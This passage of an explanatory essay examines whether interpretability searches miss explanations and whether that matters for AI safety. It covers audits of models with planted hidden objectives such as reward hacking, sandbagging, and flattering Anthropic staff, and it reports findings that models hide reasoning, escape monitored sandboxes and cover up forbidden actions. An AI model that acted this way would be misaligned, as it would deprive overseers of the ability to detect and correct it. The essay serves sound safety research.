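Their remedy is to estimate which edges matter for each example, group examples with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. In all seven clear cases, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed one in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method was no more consistent than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups to match the number of variants in these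 tests, which helped the method.

### Tests that could settle a particular case

The two papers don't contradict each other. A model may copy rare and common words in the same way but use different mechanisms for the first and eighth objects in a list. Both papers test each circuit on the other circuit's examples, which is much more informative than comparing the circuits' edges. If both circuits work on both kinds of example, there is little reason to think the model uses two mechanisms.

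The test has to keep only the edges that belong to each circuit. Many studies also keep every other edge that leaves a component in the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look faithful and hide real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised the accuracy of their shared core by 0.22 to 0.85.

If one or both circuits fail on the other's examples, the next step is to take the whole network and ablate the parts specific to each circuit. If removing each set breaks only that circuit's examples, there are probably two mechanisms. The networks with two rules behaved this way. This test would be especially useful for Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way pairs.

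Circuits found on the same examples need a different test. For the two "Mary" circuits, researchers could remove only the edges unique to the first circuit, then only those unique to the second, and then both sets.

| First circuit's own edges removed | Second circuit's own edges removed | Both sets removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | There are two routes, and either is enough |
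| Works | Works | Works | The shared edges or a third route can do the task |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The network normally relies on both sets |

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some philosophers and researchers think an explanation only needs to be useful. If two explanations predict what a network will do and help people control it, there is no need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

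They also describe a recent dispute on this point. One group of researchers warned that interventions meant to confirm an explanation can activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation may misrepresent how the network works. Another group replied, among other things, that the explanation still let people predict and control the network.

Others want an explanation to describe what actually happens inside the network, so they see incompatible explanations as a problem even if they make the same predictions. For people who take this view, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They don't show that such standards would leave only one explanation, and they doubt that a single explanation is always achievable.

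Usefulness seems a reasonable standard for choosing between explanations, but which ones are useful depends on the task. Any faithful circuit is enough to predict a network's answers on familiar inputs, but finding one is not enough to disable a behaviour that the network can produce in several ways.

Disagreement also matters for official documentation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many parts are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same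 size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

### Reporting more than the winner

Whichever view is right, if a program prints only the best-scoring explanation, readers can't tell how close the runner-up's score was or whether the runner-up was a completely different explanation.

Researchers who study decision trees, which classify examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a better way to report results. They list every tree that is nearly as good as the best one and call this list the Rashomon set. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it as all trees T for which

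C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) · C(T*).

Here C is a tree's loss, which combines its error rate with a penalty for size, and T* is the tree with the lowest loss. If ε is 0.05, the set contains every tree whose loss is at most 5% above the minimum.

Such a set may contain more than 10^12 trees, even with only ten features and trees up to four questions deep. Arslan and colleagues therefore wrote a program that lists trees in order of cost, so a user who stops after the first hundred knows they are the best hundred. The program keeps a sorted list of options for each branch and combines them only as needed. If the left branch has options with costs of 0.10 and 0.40, and the right branch has options with costs of 0.10 and 0.32, the three lowest combined costs are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50.

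*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes a search that could produce a similar list for a neuron. To do so, the search would discard a formula only if its upper bound was more than, say, 1% below the best score guaranteed so far. It would then report both "pink mountain" and "rubble" for neuron 41, because the two formulas differ in IoU by about 0.6%. The search would take longer because it could prune less.

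*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies the idea to explanations generated by language models. But its definition includes only explanations close to the true one, which nobody knows for most networks. A list for interpretability would have to rely on scores instead, so any faults in the scores would also affect the list.

Listing every circuit that fits equally well is infeasible for language models, but a sample is still useful. To get one, researchers can run a search several times, penalise overlap with earlier circuits, or search separately for different groups of examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This removes noise, but like Anani and colleagues' method, it can drop edges that substitute for one another. It would be better to report how often each edge appears and which edges seem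 to be substitutes.

A sample can also show what the alternatives have in common. The twenty "Mary" circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found with the overlap penalty have about 930 edges each, and 11 edges appear in all twenty. Someone who saw only one circuit couldn't tell which 11 those were.

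## Whether missed explanations are a safety problem

Most of the misses that researchers have measured concern harmless things, such as whether a neuron responds to lamps or chairs. They would matter more if people relied on the same kinds of search to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe. The argument for worrying about them has four premises:

1. Searches miss explanations.
2. Some of the missed explanations concern dangerous behaviour.
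3. People would take an empty search as reassurance.
4. Nothing else would catch the behaviour.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. For example, if a monitor would catch the behaviour anyway, a poor search wastes effort but doesn't put anyone in danger.

### Misses that would mislead an auditor

Searches do miss explanations. In four image networks, beam search returned a formula with a lower IoU than the best one for about 7 to 28% of neurons. Circuit searches that corrupt one edge at a time can also overlook the inputs to an OR gate.

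The best objection to treating missed explanations as a safety problem is that safety work rarely needs the best explanation. Suppose a neuron in a language model fires when users ask how to hide money from the tax authorities. A program that labels it "questions about tax" has missed the best explanation, but an auditor who reads the label will still know where to look. The label "numbers and percentages" would be a much worse miss. The miss rates for beam search include every shortfall in IoU, so they probably overstate how often a search would mislead an auditor. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in a large language model.

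### Random and systematic misses

Whether a search would miss dangerous behaviour depends partly on whether its misses are random or systematic. If one run finds a mechanism with probability p, and the runs are independent, then n runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has a 0.7 chance of finding the mechanism, three independent runs find it with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, so a few more runs will usually fix a random miss. But if the mechanism lies in a blind spot of the search method, the chance stays at 0 no matter how many times the search is repeated.

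A single recall figure doesn't show whether a search misses mechanisms at random or misses the same ones every time. Suppose researchers plant 100 mechanisms in a network and one run finds 70. The search may have a 70% chance of finding each mechanism, or it may always find the same 70. A second run would help distinguish these cases. If the misses are random, it should find about 21 of the 30 that the first run missed. If the search always misses the same ones, it will find none of them.

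Nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network has, so two runs that return the same list may have found all of them or may have missed the same ones. Changing the method, the data or the language model that proposes the hypotheses is a better check than repeating the same search.

### Dangerous mechanisms that could fall into a blind spot

Missed explanations are most clearly a safety problem when a behaviour has a rare trigger. Most explainers score their hypotheses on activations recorded from a set of inputs, so they can't detect behaviour that none of those inputs triggers. OpenAI's researchers used 50,000 texts to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. If one text in a million triggers a behaviour, a random sample of that size has about a 5% chance of including one. Searching the same texts again doesn't help, and raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about three million. No sample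 is large enough if the trigger never occurs in the source the texts come from.

Redundant pathways, such as the inputs to an OR gate, can also hide a mechanism but not the behaviour it produces, since the model still misbehaves when given the right prompt. They cause trouble when developers try to remove a behaviour by disabling the only pathway they know about. Ordinary testing would show that the behaviour remains, unless the second pathway works only on inputs that the tests leave out.

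Some dangerous behaviour involves concepts outside the vocabulary. Broden's visual concepts can't express "the user works for the company that made this model", and nobody would train a probe for that idea without already suspecting it mattered. A sentence can express it, but the language model that writes the explanations has to propose it. Current language models were trained on a great deal of text about AI risk, so they would probably propose well-known dangers, such as deception, early on. They seem more likely to miss a danger that nobody has written about.

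Developers can unintentionally make a search's blind spots more important by removing the harmful mechanisms it finds. Suppose a network has 100 harmful mechanisms, 10 of them in a blind spot. A search finds 81 of the other 90, and developers remove those. Of the 19 that remain, more than half are in the blind spot. The network is safer, but running the same search again would be much less informative.

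Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could plant behaviour in some kinds of network that no efficient test would detect.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can test the worry directly by training a model to misbehave in a specific way and asking others to find out what it does. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams examined a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

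Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some are obvious in ordinary conversation, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. They trained each version on either documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that show it, and then gave it weaker or stronger training against confessing to it.

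Sheshadri and colleagues investigated each model with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools. In each run, it could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Five tools that use the model's internals were then added, one at a time. The table shows the average change in success rate for each group of 14 models.

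| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across all four groups, the internal tools made almost no difference on average. One tool, which pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, did much to lower that average. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with it, partly because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have. This implies that the other four tools added about three points on average.

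Tools that work only with text did better. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of replying in a chat. But most of the gain came from models trained on documents, which tend to reproduce such documents when they continue a text. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and strongly discouraged from confessing during training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

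These results are only weak evidence against looking inside models. Three of the internal tools, including the one based on SAE features, used activations from just 50 generic prompts at a single layer. The SAE tool also kept only the 50 most active features at each token, removed those that seemed merely grammatical, and skipped tokens whose features had no common theme. Without such filters, the agent would get more output than it could use, but each filter could discard the feature that matters.

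### What the repeated runs show

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about laws regulating AI. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent's success depended heavily on its tools. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that runs are independent and that the observed rate is the true rate.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Chance that at least one of three runs finds it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
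|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 18% | 47 |
| SAE features | 8 of 16 | 88% | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 99.8% | 2 |
| Varied text openings | 15 of 16 | Over 99.9% | 2 |

A rough explanation can be enough to expose a bias. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) features related only to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, but they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Repeating the chat-only search would eventually find this bias too, but changing the tool takes far fewer runs.

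Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. It seems to have missed the behaviour systematically because the trigger is rare, since generic prompts are unlikely to mention where the user works. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

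Even if a search failed in all 16 runs, that would not prove the miss is systematic, because a search that succeeds 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

Different tools also miss different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested each model in dozens of scenarios. In 41 of 64 runs with these summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. The agent relied too much on the summaries and often tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

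In some runs the agent had the evidence but never formed the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool found closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one from a large space. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do considerably better.

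### An audit that went badly

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that do worse on tests than they could, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two.

In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged the three that were not. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Probes of the models' activations correctly indicated deception in one model, but harmless quirks in the others caused false positives, and the auditors found the results hard to trust. After the game, both teams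 tried other internal methods, including SAEs. Some looked promising, but the teams already knew which models were hiding their abilities.

The first team deliberately made the models hard to audit, so behaviour that arises by accident may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues also note that it could be harder to find if a model adapts to resist the auditors.

Few studies, if any, have traced a safety failure to a search shortcut such as a narrow beam or a one-edge test. In the audits, people and agents missed hidden behaviour, but the cause could have been the prompts, the tools, the agent's reasoning or lack of time. To isolate the effect of a shortcut, researchers could plant a behaviour in a network small enough to search exhaustively. If the exhaustive search found it and the usual search didn't, the shortcut would be the cause. Until someone does this, the claim that shortcuts hide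 dangerous mechanisms is mostly an extrapolation from cases where they hid harmless ones.

### How much reassurance an empty search justifies

An empty search does justify some reassurance. Suppose a share h of models have a hidden behaviour, an audit finds it in a share r of those, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit of a model finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour anyway is

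h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + 1 − h).

Suppose h, the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, is 10% before an audit, and r is the chance that the audit finds the behaviour if it is there. The best tool in AuditBench had a success rate of 58.0%. If r is 58.0%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has the behaviour from 10% to 4.5%. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance falls only to 8.0%. If the behaviour lies in a blind spot, the chance stays at 10%.

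Taking more comfort than this would be a mistake. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and warn that safety guarantees based on it may fail unexpectedly. False confidence seems most likely when the person relying on a result didn't produce it. For example, a lawmaker who learns that an audit found nothing may not think to ask what it could have found. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) says that safety-minded lawmakers and policy researchers increasingly want independent organisations to audit AI companies, but that too few people have the skills to do it.

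Auditors can also make the opposite mistake, as they did when they wrongly accused three models of hiding their abilities. But those auditors knew that some of the models were probably hiding abilities, whereas a company about to release a product has reasons to hope that its model is not. How decision-makers respond when a search finds nothing is an open question, but an experiment could answer it fairly easily.

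Beam search always returns a formula, and a language model nearly always writes a description, so false reassurance may come more often from a harmless-sounding explanation than from a missing one. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, counts an explanation as a failure if it makes users trust a wrong answer, and proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. For safety, this is a better test than IoU because a description can fit most of a neuron's activations and still omit the case an auditor needs to know about.

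### Other ways of catching the behaviour

It is not true today that nothing else would catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers, from probes of a model's activations through AI reviewers to people. In AuditBench, the three most successful tools used only text. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its abilities, although nobody had explained how they hid them. (Some innocent models improved too, so this worked better as a remedy than as a test.)

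Monitoring can also help with rare triggers. A search before release may never include the trigger, but a monitor is running when a user supplies it. The monitor has to detect the behaviour the first time it happens, and early enough to stop it.

The main worry is that monitoring is becoming less effective. Much of it depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigation were likely to change.

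The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, has since tracked these changes. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

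A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

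In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitors useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

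OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models with better pretraining solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

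Searching a model's internals could make up for some of this loss if it catches what monitors miss. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous behaviours and an internal search misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 5% get past both. If the search also misses everything the monitor misses, 10% still get through, the same as without the search. Improving the search on behaviours that monitors already catch would therefore do little for safety.

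### Useful signals or full explanations

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have decided that full explanations are not the most urgent goal. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which raises concerns about monitoring. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why.

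Lindsey adds that the worry about monitoring makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change of focus a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. One influential example, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

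A signal can be useful even if nobody can explain it. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is deceptive, but reviewers only have to examine about 1% of all the answers. Engineers can measure both rates on labelled examples, so the probe is useful even if a search has missed the circuit behind the deception.

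The argument for stronger evidence is that those labelled examples contain only kinds of deception that somebody has thought of, so a probe's success on them is little evidence that it would detect new kinds. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim. Waiting for examples to label is also a poor plan when a mistake could be catastrophic. To claim that a model has no hidden aim, and not just that nobody has noticed one, researchers need evidence that covers mechanisms nobody has imagined.

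No current method provides that evidence for a large language model. Proofs that a circuit matches its network exist only for networks with a few dozen parts, and the limits on what a fast search missed in larger models cover only the effects of single components. For now, work on signals seems more useful than work on guarantees. Guarantees are still worth pursuing, because even a very good signal can't support the claim that a model has no hidden aim.

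Explanations matter more after an incident, when the model's behaviour is already known but investigators still have to find its cause. If two explanations fit equally well and the search returns only the wrong one, developers may try a fix that doesn't work.

### What a negative finding should state

"We found no hidden objectives" could describe a week of careful work or a single prompt. A reader can judge such a finding only by knowing which hypotheses the search could express, which data it used, how much searching it did, and how often it finds things that are really there. An invented example might look like this:

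| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Language | One-sentence descriptions of SAE features at one layer, with no analysis of attention heads |
| Data | 200,000 conversations in English, none longer than 4,000 words |
| Search budget | Four hypotheses per feature, three runs, 160 person-hours of review |
| Measured recall | 17 of 20 planted behaviours: all 12 that appear in ordinary conversation, and 5 of 8 with a rare trigger |

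Each entry helps a reader see what the search could have missed. This search could easily have missed behaviour that appears only in Chinese or only in very long conversations. Recall was 85% overall but much lower for behaviours with rare triggers. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 20 planted behaviours, eight of them with rare triggers. The 95% confidence interval is 62% to 97% for all 20 and 24% to 91% for the eight.

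Some researchers already report much of this. Taylor and colleagues list the hours and methods the auditors had in each phase of the sandbagging game, and say that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few for quantitative guarantees. Sheshadri and colleagues state how many tokens and guesses their agent had. But all 56 of their models have a planted behaviour, so their success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. A useful test would include some models with no planted behaviour and not tell the auditors which ones they are.

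UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A report that a monitor raised no alarm should therefore also state how many planted incidents the monitor caught.

Recall on planted behaviours may be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Recall also depends heavily on the training method. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired a dangerous behaviour by accident, so a cautious auditor would report the lowest recall as well as the average.
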